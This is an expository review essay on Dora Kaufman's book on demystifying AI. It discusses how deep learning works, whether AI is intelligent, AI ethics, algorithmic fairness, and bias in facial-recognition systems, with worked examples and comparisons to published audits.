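# Dora Kaufman's book Desmistificando a inteligência artificial (2022)

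## The book, its author and its aim

Dora Kaufman's *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial* (2022), in English "Demystifying artificial intelligence", is a collection of short essays on artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers in Brazil. Autêntica, of Belo Horizonte, published the book. Kaufman first wrote the essays as columns for *Época Negócios*, a business magazine. They cover what AI is, how it works, and its effects on employment, privacy, public health, regulation and other areas.

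Kaufman is a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP), where she teaches in a program on intelligence technologies and digital design. Her doctorate is in media. According to the Wilson Center's profile *Dora Kaufman*, she earned it at the University of São Paulo, with a research stay at the Sorbonne, and then did two postdocs, one of them at the graduate engineering institute of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. She contributes to the newspaper *O Globo* and the business newspaper *Valor Econômico*, and in 2019 she published a book on whether AI would overtake human intelligence. Two computer scientists, Fabio Gagliardi Cozman of the University of São Paulo and Davi Geiger of New York University, wrote the preface and the afterword of the 2022 book.

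### A book made of columns

The online bookshop Natubrazil dates the columns from June 2019 to April 2022 and advertises the book's "accessible language". The contents page lists an introduction, 70 pieces in 12 thematic parts, and a short glossary. The pieces and part dividers take up 274 pages, so the average piece is a little under four pages long.

| Part, in the book's order | Pieces | Pages, with dividers |
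|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals and logic of AI | 7 | 24 |
| AI and the labor market | 6 | 28 |
| Justice and ethics in AI | 8 | 28 |
| AI and the problem of bias | 5 | 20 |
| The data economy and the power of big tech | 8 | 32 |
| Regulatory initiatives | 6 | 26 |
| AI and health | 4 | 18 |
| AI against covid-19 | 6 | 22 |
| AI and the climate | 3 | 12 |
| AI and culture | 2 | 10 |
| Human-machine interaction | 9 | 30 |
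| Thinking about the future | 6 | 24 |

Only a tenth of the pieces are in the part on how AI works. The four parts on ethics, bias, the data economy and regulation contain 27 pieces, and the part on the labor market brings the total to 33, almost half the book. The part on human-machine interaction has the most pieces and the most varied titles, with subjects including James Joyce, loneliness and the video game *Fortnite*.

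The count for the first part somewhat understates Kaufman's interest in what AI is, because she returned to that question in other parts of the book. The covid-19 part ends with a piece whose title calls AI "pure statistics", the climate part has one whose title denies that AI is either intelligent or artificial, and the part on interaction has one on anthropomorphism, the habit of describing machines in human terms. Titles alone don't establish her arguments, but these three show her coming back to the same point from very different subjects.

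Many of the titles show what prompted Kaufman to write. She wrote about two documentaries (*Coded Bias* and *The Social Dilemma*), Google's AI guidebook, the European proposal for an AI law, Lina Khan's chairmanship of the US Federal Trade Commission, and the pandemic. Some themes recur because they kept returning to the news. Four titles, spread over two parts, concern facial recognition or the face, and two others refer to Orwell.

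Because the book is a collection of short columns, readers can open it anywhere, which suits those with no background. The format leaves little room for long chains of reasoning, since the introduction has at most ten pages and most columns have three or four. Grouping by theme also puts columns from different years next to each other, so the date of a claim matters more than its place in the book. Kaufman's position is probably best read as a set of convictions that she applied to one case after another over three years, rather than as a single thesis developed from start to finish.

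Kaufman seems to have written for managers and curious non-specialists, as 14 of the 70 titles are questions such readers would ask. These include whether you are prepared to work in the 21st century, whether one can make art with AI, and whether algorithms are affecting our capacity to decide.

### What "demystifying" means

Kaufman uses "demystifying" to mean replacing both inflated hopes and exaggerated fears of AI with an account of how it works. This double aim is clearest in the title of a piece in the book's last part, "Supervalorização e demonização da inteligência artificial" (the overvaluing and demonising of AI). In the abstract of a later review, *AI, human skills and the "feared" ethics*, Magalhães (2025) mentions only the fears, crediting the book with "deconstructing exaggerated fears". Judging by Kaufman's later writing, countering those fears may be the less important half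 of her aim.

Kaufman set out the pair more fully in an August 2025 essay, "Between utopias, dystopias and what really matters", which appeared in SSIR Brasil's *Futuros possíveis* (2025), a special issue of the Brazilian edition of the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. The essay's introductory text sets aside both "myths of conscious machines" and apocalyptic threats, and describes the real task as understanding how systems that neither reason nor comprehend the world affect democracies and human values. Kaufman cites experts who see the present danger as the mistaken belief that AI has surpassed human intelligence, because people who believe this hand over critical decisions without thinking. On this view, overvaluing AI already causes harm, since a hospital or court can make bad decisions with existing systems if its staff trust the output too much.

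The essay also traces the sources of the mystification, starting with the field's name. Kaufman recounts that John McCarthy, who organized the 1956 Dartmouth College meeting that founded the field, had first used the term "automata studies", which drew little attention. "Artificial intelligence" drew more because it invited people to think of the machine as something like a person, and Kaufman argues that companies now exploit the same ambiguity to keep users engaged. She dates the term to the meeting, but McCarthy and his colleagues had already used it in their 1955 funding proposal. If she is right about the name's effect, enthusiasts and alarmists both make the mistake of crediting the machine with a mind, then disagree about whether to welcome it.

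Kaufman criticises AI without dismissing it as mostly a sham. In a 2025 interview in Rodrigues, Malheiro and colleagues' *Inteligência Artificial*, a volume of conversations with four scholars, she credited facial analysis with real benefits in security and health before discussing the discrimination that came with it. The covid-19 part of the 2022 book seems, on the surface, similarly balanced, with a piece on AI's leading role against the disease directly before one on its limitations. In the interview she also said that AI is not neutral, and that most systems come from firms whose aim of delivering value to shareholders often conflicts with what is best for society. She called the enthusiasm of the technology industry and the media deliberately exaggerated.

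One difficulty with the stated aim is that explaining how present systems work can correct false beliefs about them but settles much less about what later systems will be able to do. People who fear or hope for a great deal from AI are often thinking of those later systems. Kaufman does make forecasts. In the same interview, she said that the idea of artificial general intelligence (a machine with human-level cognition) being close "could not be further from reality", and she gave technical reasons. Her argument against dystopian predictions instead followed the economist Daron Acemoğlu, who holds that the future of AI depends on decisions societies make now, so no bad outcome is fixed in advance. That is a reason to act, but a bad outcome could still be quite likely. It therefore seems fair to judge Kaufman's explanations and forecasts separately, because the explanations could hold up well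 even if the forecasts fail.

### Why lay readers should know how AI works

In a 2025 interview, three years after the book, Kaufman gave her fullest explanation of why a reader of a business magazine needs to know how AI works, not just how to use it. She argued for AI literacy, a working public understanding of how AI functions, what it can do and what risks it carries.

Kaufman told Rodrigues and colleagues that laws on AI are plainly necessary but hard to write and expensive to enforce, and that the state's main adversaries in regulating AI are the large American technology companies. Because these companies run the digital infrastructure on which society and the state depend, they see technological trends before the regulator does and can steer them to suit their own interests. She concluded that governments and the public need tools besides regulation, including literacy campaigns that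 explain the logic of the technology and its potential harms.

Kaufman cited media literacy as a precedent. Finland treats it as an essential civic skill and includes it in the school curriculum, and Estonia teaches it in lessons on the national language. She argued that media literacy programs should also cover AI, since it now mediates much of people's communication.

Her other two reasons are more practical. The first is professional, since knowledge workers in particular must learn about AI, including the principles for governing it, to stay competitive. The second is legal. Kaufman cited Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which she described in 2025 as requiring companies that provide or deploy AI systems to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. She also cited a 2024 California law on school curricula, Beijing's decision to require at least eight hours of AI teaching a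 year in its schools from September 2025, and a provision on staff training in the AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024.

Later in the interview, Kaufman made a point that is perhaps the best reply to the comparison with engines, though she did not present it as one. She said that one of the greatest mistakes in using AI is to assume that a system is objective and neutral because a machine does the processing. A driver who knows nothing about engines will usually notice when the car stops, but a manager who assumes that a biased ranking of job applicants is impartial gets no such warning. Her example was a résumé-screening system at Amazon that had learned from ten years of mostly male applications and favored men. A reader can learn from a four-page column that such systems learn from past examples, and knowing this is enough to make the reader ask what the examples were.

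The civic argument is weaker. If the problem is that a few companies control the infrastructure, a better-informed public does not by itself reduce that control. Kaufman seems aware of this, since she listed literacy alongside flexible regulation, skilled people and long-term state strategy. Her Finnish and Estonian examples show that governments can put such teaching into schools, but she offered no evidence on whether pupils then judge information better, or whether the effect would carry over from news to algorithms. AI literacy looks well supported as protection for individuals and organizations that use these systems, but more speculative as a counterweight to big tech.

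Kaufman gave the interview three years after the book came out, so it may not reflect her aims in writing it. But her interest in literacy predates 2025. *IA na educação* (Gonsales and Kaufman, 2023) had already examined the history of technology in Brazilian schools, where learning to program had become the main symbol of an active student, and its subtitle describes a path from programming to data literacy. The 2022 book also covers both subjects that Kaufman later wanted in a literacy campaign, with one part on how AI works and several on what can go wrong.

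### Before ChatGPT

The book dates from the last months before chatbots became a mass product. Its final column is from April 2022. Suaiden's review, *KAUFMAN, Dora. Desmistificando a inteligência artificial* (2022), appeared in a Brazilian information-science journal on August 22, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. Popular books since then have tended to start from that release. The introduction to Alta Books' *Dominando a IA* (2025), for instance, presents it as AI's "eureka" moment. None of Kaufman's 70 titles mentions a language model or generative AI, the kind of system that produces text and images. The closest are those on therapeutic chatbots, talking to machines by voice, and the question about making art.

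Kaufman's first reaction to ChatGPT was to demystify it. In March 2023 she told Pesquisa FAPESP (2023), the magazine of São Paulo's state research foundation, that it was not revolutionary, and that the public saw it as revolutionary possibly because it offered a new kind of interactive solution. She had a good case on the technology, since according to the magazine ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a more advanced version of an existing model, with a friendly conversational interface. But only a small group of users had tried the earlier model, while anyone could use ChatGPT free of charge, and a technology that isn't new to engineers can still change a great deal by reaching more people. By 2025 Kaufman was speaking of an "explosion" of generative AI and describing its capacity to produce disinformation at scale as a significant threat to democracy. In that interview she noted that another author's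 2022 book on AI and democracy came before the explosion, as did her own book.

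## How the book explains AI, and whether AI is intelligent

While the columns were appearing, Kaufman also explained deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, in an academic article, *Inteligência Artificial e os desafios éticos* (Kaufman, 2021). The article is mainly about ethics, but it starts with how deep learning works because Kaufman traces part of the ethical harm to the technique's limits. It is probably the best guide to the technical ideas behind the book. Judging by their titles, columns in the book's first part cover the same subjects, including neural networks and the brain, interpretability, and the quality of training data.

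### From labeled scans to a probability

Early AI researchers wanted machines to do things that people do by intuition, such as recognizing a spoken word or a face. Attempts to write down the rules for these tasks with formal languages and logical inference failed. The alternative was machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from examples. Deep learning does this with many-layered artificial neural networks. Kaufman dates its success from 2012, when it became more accurate than other methods, especially with images and speech.

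Kaufman defines deep learning as a "mathematical-statistical function" that maps input values to output values. The function works in layers, each building its representations from simpler ones in the previous layer. In an image network, for instance, early layers typically respond to edges and later ones to whole shapes.

Kaufman's example is a system that judges whether a tumor in a CT scan is cancerous. Developers first collect a large set of scans labeled as cancerous or not. The network passes the pixels of each scan through its layers and produces a number. Training compares that number with the label and adjusts the weights, which are numbers that set how much each input counts. After many such adjustments, the network can estimate the probability of cancer in a new scan, always with some room for error.

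Kaufman emphasizes that the system itself sets the weights. An optimization procedure, not a developer, determines from the examples which pixels matter. People still make many choices, including the labels and, as she told Rodrigues and colleagues, the number of layers and the number of nodes in each.

Kaufman's article could mislead a lay reader when it adds that these networks project future scenarios and estimate when they will happen, which allows people to take preventive measures. That describes a forecasting system, but the tumor network estimates something that is already true or false of the patient.

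### One neuron and one wrong label

A single artificial neuron is enough to show what training does. The numbers here are invented for illustration and do not come from Kaufman. Suppose a neuron receives two measurements from a scan, 0.8 and 0.2, and has weights of 1.0 and −0.5. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7

A logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), then converts this sum, z, into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0.7 becomes 0.67, which the neuron's users would read as a 67% probability of cancer.

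In a standard training step, each weight changes by the learning rate times the error (the label minus the output) times that weight's input. With a learning rate of 1, the same scan changes the weights very differently depending on its label.

| | Correct label, 1 (cancer) | Wrong label, 0 (no cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Error | +0.33 | −0.67 |
| First weight after the step | 1.27 | 0.47 |
| Second weight after the step | −0.43 | −0.63 |
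| New output for the same scan | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The wrong label moves the output about twice as far as the correct one does, because the output was already closer to the right answer, so the wrong label produces a larger error. Training the neuron again on the same scan with the correct label brings the output back to only 0.63, and it takes a second correct step to pass the starting point. The procedure can't detect a wrong label, because the label is its only information about the right answer.

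This helps to explain a column in the book's first part. The column's title means roughly "A dataset for training an AI algorithm is not sausage: the quality of the 'ingredients' is critical". The joke is presumably that a sausage maker can grind up poor cuts without anyone noticing. In her 2021 article, Kaufman lists labeling errors among the causes of biased results and says that people usually discover the bias late, when its origin is hard to find. The neuron shows one reason for this, since someone who inspects the weights 0.47 and −0.63 afterwards cannot tell that a label was wrong.

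Large datasets offer some protection against random labeling errors, which partly cancel out, but not against errors that all go the same way. If the specialists who labeled the scans regularly missed one kind of tumor, more scans labeled by the same specialists would train the network to miss it more consistently.

### Data, computing power and opacity

Kaufman lists four limits of deep learning. It needs abundant data, it needs powerful hardware, its models are opaque, and its results can be biased because of the developers' decisions or poor training data. Deep learning needs so much data because each example changes the weights only slightly, and a large network has many weights.

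The need for computing power is partly a question of national policy. In a *Valor Econômico* column, Kaufman (2025) asked why processing data abroad costs 25% less than in Brazil, even with the same provider. She pointed to taxes on IT equipment, which can reach 60%, and to its short useful life of five to seven years. Training a model tolerates delays in data transfer, so Brazilian customers can easily send that work abroad. Computing power has also become less of a limit since 2021. Kaufman told Rodrigues and colleagues that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, appeared to need less computing to reach the same quality, and that its smaller versions could run on weaker devices.

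Opacity, or the black box problem, is the difficulty of explaining how a network turned its input into its output. It would remain even if a company published every weight. Anyone can read the two weights of the neuron above and see that the first measurement counts toward cancer and the second against it. But a modern network can have billions of weights, and each layer works on the results of the layer before, so a single weight rarely means anything a doctor would recognize. Kaufman attributes opacity to this growing abstraction from layer to layer. Following the mathematician Cédric Villani, who led France's AI strategy task force, she also describes a trade-off between accuracy and transparency.

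In 2021, Kaufman rejected the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's suggestion that explainable AI might work if the duty to explain fell on people, as it does when a doctor explains a procedure to a patient. She argued that this does not reduce the problem, because the technique is too opaque for people to understand. That seems too strong. A doctor can give a patient good reasons for a decision, such as the system's error rate and the result of a biopsy, without tracing the system's weights. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

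Kaufman's later discussion of opacity, in a 2025 essay for SSIR Brasil, is more useful. She argues that people can explain the decisions they make at each stage of producing an AI system, because those decisions are their own, but that the network's computation is much harder to explain. She also observes that people and organizations are opaque, since intuition and emotion influence human decisions and companies keep theirs secret for commercial reasons. Opacity is then a matter of degree, and a given network may or may not be harder to question than the person it would replace.

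### "Pure statistics"

The book's bluntest statement about the nature of AI is the title of a column in the covid-19 part, "A inteligência artificial não é inteligente, é pura estatística" (artificial intelligence is not intelligent, it is pure statistics). Another column concerns anthropomorphism, and Kaufman refers in its subtitle to mistakes in borrowing human language. Together with her later essays, the two titles suggest an argument:

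1. Current AI fits statistical functions to data.
2. Such functions do not understand anything.
3. AI is therefore not intelligent.
4. Fears of conscious or all-powerful machines are therefore misplaced.

This is a reconstruction from the titles and the later writing, not a summary of the two columns.

The claim that AI fits statistical functions to data is a fair description of how a neural network learns, but a less complete one of whole AI systems. In the SSIR Brasil essay, Kaufman argues that human reasoning involves searching through possible courses of action, and that neural networks lack this ability. Yet the same essay cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves no human player had made. AlphaGo combined its neural networks with a search through possible continuations of the game, so engineers may be able to add to a system what a neural network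 lacks on its own.

Calling AI "statistics" also describes how it works without setting any limit on what it can do. Kaufman suggested a way to find that limit in a 2025 interview with Rodrigues and colleagues, where she called solving mathematical problems a "decisive test" of the potential of large language models. She thought that these models recognized patterns efficiently but could not emulate human reasoning. She also described the output of generative AI as a kind of "resumão", a big summary of what people had already published.

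The systems have since done very well on that test. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as *The New York Times* reported in "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science" (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The AI could not have found this result by summarizing the published literature, which did not contain it and included many results that assumed the opposite. Calling these models "pure statistics", whether or not that is accurate, gave readers no reason to expect them to fail at such a problem.

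### Correlation and cause

A mathematical proof does little to settle whether a system understands why things happen in the physical world. Kaufman has a better argument on that question, which she takes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2011 for work that included causal reasoning. Data may show that patients who took a drug recovered faster than those who did not, without showing whether the drug was the reason. To find out, one has to ask what would have happened to the same patients without the drug. Kaufman argues in the SSIR Brasil essay that neural networks establish only correlations, so they cannot answer such counterfactual questions or tell a meaningful pattern from a coincidence.

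In *Barreiras reais para a adoção plena da IA*, a *Valor Econômico* column on the barriers to adopting AI, Kaufman (2026) writes that current AI bases its answers on historical patterns and does not build alternative scenarios based on cause and effect. Her examples are questions a manager wants answered, such as what will happen to the profit margin if the price falls by 10%, or what would change if a product came out in March instead of October.

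The argument works well against a network that has only passive records of the past. But the difficulty comes from the records, so a human analyst with nothing else would face it too. People overcome it by running experiments. A system that can run experiments, or that learns from text reporting them, also has access to causal evidence. Researchers can test how well current systems use that evidence, but Kaufman cites no such tests in the essay or the column.

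She does not treat the gap as permanent. The February 2026 column describes "world models", systems that would learn how the world works from direct observation, somewhat as a child does, and test hypotheses before acting. Cultures, social classes and generations see the world differently, so she asks whose common sense the models would contain. She also asks how a manager could trust a simulation whose assumptions are as obscure as those of present systems. If machines may eventually reason about causes, the verdict of "pure statistics" applies only to the current stage of the technology and needs regular checking.

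Kaufman also presents the missing "why" as a neglected reason for slow adoption, but the evidence for this is thin. She cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organizations said they used AI in some function, while about two-thirds were still experimenting or running pilots. She also says that firms treat AI as ordinary software, hand it to the IT department and leave their processes unchanged, which seems enough to explain the slow adoption. Her June column on leadership, *Liderança na era da IA* (Kaufman, 2026), favors this organizational explanation, citing a Prosci survey that traced 63% of the difficulties in implementing AI to human factors rather than technical limits.

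The June column puts the statistical account to good practical use. Kaufman tells senior managers that they are moving from programmed, deterministic machines to probabilistic ones, so they need solid governance and continuous monitoring of risk. A hospital can expect a correct payroll program to pay everyone the right amount, but it should expect even a very good tumor-detection network to be wrong about some patients, and plan for those errors.

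Kaufman distinguishes two kinds of training for this change. Staff need literacy to supervise the systems they use, while top executives need "evangelization", meaning that they should understand how AI works and adapt their strategy to it. The terms came out of the launch of an Oracle initiative for Brazilian AI startups. "Evangelization" is an odd choice for a writer who wants to deflate enthusiasm, since, as Kaufman notes, the technology industry uses "evangelist" for someone who passionately promotes something.

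### Whether ability counts as intelligence

A system that solves hard problems but has no conscious experience may or may not count as intelligent, depending on the definition. Kaufman's writing supports more than one answer.

Kaufman's SSIR Brasil essay reviews definitions of AI from textbooks, governments and research institutes. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the computer scientists who wrote a standard AI textbook, sort definitions by whether they concern thinking or acting, and whether they measure a system against human performance or rationality. There is a strong case that a system that finds a new proof acts rationally in its field, but little case that it thinks as a person does. Kaufman proposes to define AI by the task and not by the technique, so that a system counts as AI when it replaces actions that require human decisions. Under this definition, a system can be AI even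 if it is "pure statistics", because statistics is the technique it uses to do the task.

The essay opens with the physicist Richard Feynman's 1985 remark that machines would not think like people, just as airplanes do not fly like birds. Kaufman uses the comparison to show that AI does not have to copy people to be useful. The comparison also counts against the title of her column, because airplanes do fly, even though they fly differently from birds.

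Valdemar Setzer, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, objects to the field's name for a different reason. He argues in *Problemas da 'inteligência' artificial* that we don't know what intelligence is, so we can't call any kind of it artificial. He suggests "simulation of human behaviors" as a correct name. But if we don't know what intelligence is, we also can't confidently say that machines lack it.

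Amaral and Xavier (2022) also offered a competing view in the journal of Kaufman's own program at PUC-SP. Their paper, *A inteligência artificial e o novo patamar da interação humano-máquina*, described large language models as decisive steps toward stronger AI. They wrote of machines entering the human cultural world, and of their competence to produce and understand signs such as music and images. Much of the disagreement is about the word "understand", which can mean using signs skillfully or knowing the world they refer to. Kaufman means the second when she writes that language models predict words without comprehending the world the words describe.

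Kaufman's warning against anthropomorphism does not depend on settling this. Röhe and Santaella (2023), in *Confusões e dilemas da antropomorfização das inteligências artificiais*, argue that seeing generative AI as humanlike is a main source of confusion about what it can do. People speak as if these systems had feelings, or were themselves racist. Barreiro (2026) likewise objects to Portuguese phrases such as "o modelo compreende" (the model understands) and proposes more literal replacements. Kaufman put "learn" in quotation marks in her 2021 article, apparently for the same reason.

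This careful language helps people assign responsibility. If a manager calls a hiring system prejudiced, people can easily forget that someone chose its training data. But a reader who hears that a system "only" computes correlations may conclude that it cannot do much.

### Danger without a mind

Fear of a conscious machine is separate from fear of a powerful one. If present systems have no inner life, there is little reason to worry that one will wake up and resent its makers, but a machine without an inner life could still cause harm while pursuing a goal efficiently. Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the danger depends on a machine's competence, not its consciousness. If running a program would lead to the destruction of humanity, learning that the program was conscious would not change the danger.

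In the SSIR Brasil essay, Kaufman says that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who count AI among the risks to humanity's survival, are speculating about future systems, and that there is no scientific evidence that AI will match or exceed human intelligence. This reply does not rely on consciousness. Past overconfidence supports her caution. In 1967, Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation, and it was not.

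Kaufman also criticizes Ord's use of a 2016 survey of AI researchers, to which 21% responded. She objects that long-term forecasts are closer to fiction and that Ord himself admits the survey's weakness. Caution about such a survey is fair, but she misreads the result when she writes that half of the respondents expected general AI within 45 years. The survey's combined forecast was a 50% chance of general AI by then. More importantly, a lack of proof that very capable machines will arrive is weak evidence that they won't. Her own quotation from Pearl, her main authority on what machines lack, shows that he reaches no definite conclusion about how close such machines are.

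The book's last column is about a nearer danger, lethal autonomous drones, which Kaufman calls the "greatest contemporary military threat" in the column's title. Such a drone has to find a target, classify it and steer toward it, and a system can do all of this by fitting functions to data. It can kill people without consciousness or general intelligence. Drones also don't fit Kaufman's later diagnosis that the present danger comes from people who believe AI has surpassed human intelligence, because a commander could know a drone's exact error rate and still launch it.

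Like the tumor network, a network that identifies targets produces a probability, so someone has to choose how high it must be for the weapon to fire. Some people above that threshold will have been misidentified as targets. A hospital can check a doubtful scan with a biopsy, but an autonomous weapon may fire before anyone checks its classification.

Brazilian writers have since addressed military uses of AI. Ramos (2026), in *Implicações éticas da inteligência artificial em sistemas autônomos no contexto da defesa*, examines how armed forces delegate critical decisions to automated systems, and describes strategic advantage as shifting from physical force toward information, algorithms and infrastructure. The State University of Campinas newspaper, Jornal da Unicamp, reported on a dissertation by Pereira, who says official documents do not confirm the identity of most civilians killed in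 drone attacks. Pereira also worries about the AI bill before Brazil's Congress, which, according to the newspaper, would allow the use of AI in lethal weapons for national defense.

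## The ethical and social harms the book warns of

Kaufman gave one column in the book's part on justice and ethics the title "Ética é objeto da ação humana, não existe ética da inteligência artificial" (ethics is a matter of human action, there is no ethics of artificial intelligence). She later gave reasons that fit this title in *Resenha de Ética na inteligência artificial, de Mark Coeckelbergh* (Kaufman, 2023), her review of Coeckelbergh's introduction to AI ethics. Together, the title and the review suggest this argument:

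1. Ethics concerns decisions, so it binds only those who can choose what to do for moral reasons.
2. AI systems act on the world, and their actions have moral consequences, but the systems lack awareness, free will and intentions.
3. They are therefore agents but not moral agents, and people remain responsible for what they do.

In the review, Kaufman mostly reports Coeckelbergh's view, which draws on Aristotle's idea that people are responsible only for actions they control. But she had already reached the practical conclusion in her 2021 article, where she followed Villani in arguing that a set procedure should make a human responsible at every stage. In 2025 she told Rodrigues and colleagues that "AI ethics" should concentrate on identifying and reducing risks under human supervision. The title therefore seems to mean that machines do not have ethics, rather than that AI ethics has no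 subject matter.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders separated the source of a moral action from the person responsible for it. In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), they count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state on its own, and can change the rules by which it does so. They call it a moral agent if its actions can cause good or harm, even if it has no mind. For example, a search-and-rescue dog does something good when it finds a missing person, although nobody would hold the dog responsible if it failed.

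Both sides leave responsibility with people, so part of the dispute is over the word "moral". Their disagreement matters more when nobody meant any harm. Suppose the tumor-detection network misses a patient's cancer because its labelers regularly overlooked that type of tumor. The developers did not choose the weights, the doctor could not see the error, and the labelers never met the patient. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. On Floridi and Sanders's view, a hospital can treat the system as a source of harm and withdraw it before anyone has settled who was at fault. But someone still has to compensate the patient, and Kaufman's rule of assigning responsibility in advance is more useful for that.

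### Justice in mathematics and in plain language

Many documents on AI ethics consist of general principles. Kaufman traces them to a 2017 conference of the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, which produced the 23 "Asilomar Principles". In 2021 she argued that such principles are of little use to the people who build AI because they are too abstract to turn into good practice, justice and dignity mean different things in different places, and nobody knows how to express them mathematically. She added that a system that complies at launch may stop complying once its developers add new data, so someone would have to monitor it continuously, which she considered practically unworkable at the time.

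The objection that fairness can't be expressed mathematically is only partly right. Researchers have defined fairness mathematically many times, but their definitions conflict. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Flagged applicants who would default | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
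| Defaulters whom the model flags | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Reliable applicants whom the model flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the model catches the same share of defaulters in each. Yet a reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to get a flag as one in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why the bank can't simply correct this:

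false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

Here p is the share of the group who would default, precision is the share of flagged applicants who would default, and the detection rate is the share of defaulters the model flags. If two groups have the same precision and detection rate but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags a reliable applicant.

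This conflict arose over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The program's developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims can be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

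Kaufman's wording was therefore too strong, but the conflict supports her view that ethics is a human matter. The bank cannot use a formula to decide whether reliable applicants should have the same chance in both groups or whether a flag should mean the same thing in both. Someone has to make that choice and justify it to the people it disadvantages.

In *Logic and foundations of artificial intelligence and society's reactions to maximize benefits* (Kaufman, 2024), she went further and called translation into mathematical language a prerequisite for building principles into machines. This is no longer true of language models. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a constitution for them in ordinary English. Anthropic explains in it that words such as "good" and "ethical" generally have their normal sense. The company uses the text in training, for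 instance by having Claude write and rank example answers in light of it. Training still adjusts numerical weights, but nobody has to define principles such as justice mathematically first.

This does not help with the bank's model, which cannot process text, and it does not guarantee that a language model will behave as the text describes. It also makes Kaufman's point about universality more pressing, because one company's staff now choose the values for a model that people use in many countries.

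### Where bias enters

Algorithmic bias is systematic error that falls more heavily on some groups. Kaufman argues that it can begin when developers turn a goal into something a computer can calculate and decide which variables to include. A bank that wants "good customers", for instance, has to define them by something it can measure. These choices come before the training data, which people usually blame for the bias.

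Data collection can leave people out. Kaufman noted in a 2021 article that at the end of March 2020 only six of the twenty countries worst hit by covid-19 published figures by sex, although men were substantially more likely to die of it. She also told Rodrigues and colleagues that internet images come mostly from developed countries, where more people have good equipment, so light-skinned faces dominate. Labeling can distort the data further, because it forces complicated people into a few fixed categories.

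In other cases the data are accurate but reflect a prejudice, as with Amazon's résumé system. By Kaufman's account, the company introduced the system in 2014, noticed the bias in 2015 and dropped the system in 2017. As with systematic labeling errors, more data from the same source would not have corrected the bias.

Even when the problem is that people are missing from the data, a representative sample may not be enough. If a minority makes up 2% of a country, a proportional set of 10,000 faces contains only 200 of theirs, which may be too few for a network to learn from. Developers may have to over-represent small groups on purpose. Kaufman's 2024 article would count the resulting dataset as biased, because it describes a dataset that way if it fails to reproduce the proportions of the population.

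### Testing facial recognition

Kaufman's main evidence on facial recognition in 2021 was a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots and pictures from visa and immigration applications and border crossings. An algorithm scores the similarity of two photographs and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

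False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

Kaufman's figures for the size of the test (200 algorithms, almost 100 developers and more than 18 million images) are close to the rounded ones in NIST's announcement, but her account of the results is less exact. She writes that in some cases the algorithms misidentified Asians and African Americans up to 100 times as often as white men. Grother and colleagues report that false positive rates differed by a factor of 100 between people from different countries, and were highest for West Africans, East Africans and East Asians and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Black faces had the lowest false negative rates in US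 mugshots.

She also leaves out two findings that make the problem look easier to solve. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter, although Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes. Some developers also submitted highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups.

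Kaufman's other main source is an audit by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist determined the skin types. They then asked three commercial systems to classify each face as male or female, with these error rates:

| System | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
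|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the problem is not visible in the overall rates. To check that poor photographs were not causing the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African pictures, which were of consistent quality. All of Microsoft's errors on those pictures were on darker-skinned women.

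The figures for Microsoft that Kaufman gave Rodrigues and colleagues are correct. But she also said that Microsoft's and IBM's error rates were on average 35% higher for dark-skinned women than for white men. This does not match Buolamwini and Gebru's study, in which the average gap for the two companies was about 28 percentage points. In relative terms, "35% higher" is far too low, since IBM's error rate for darker women was more than 100 times its rate for lighter men. Kaufman concluded that the companies' training data under-represented women and people of color. That is plausible, but the companies had not disclosed their training data, and the lack of darker faces that Buolamwini and Gebru documented was in two public test sets.

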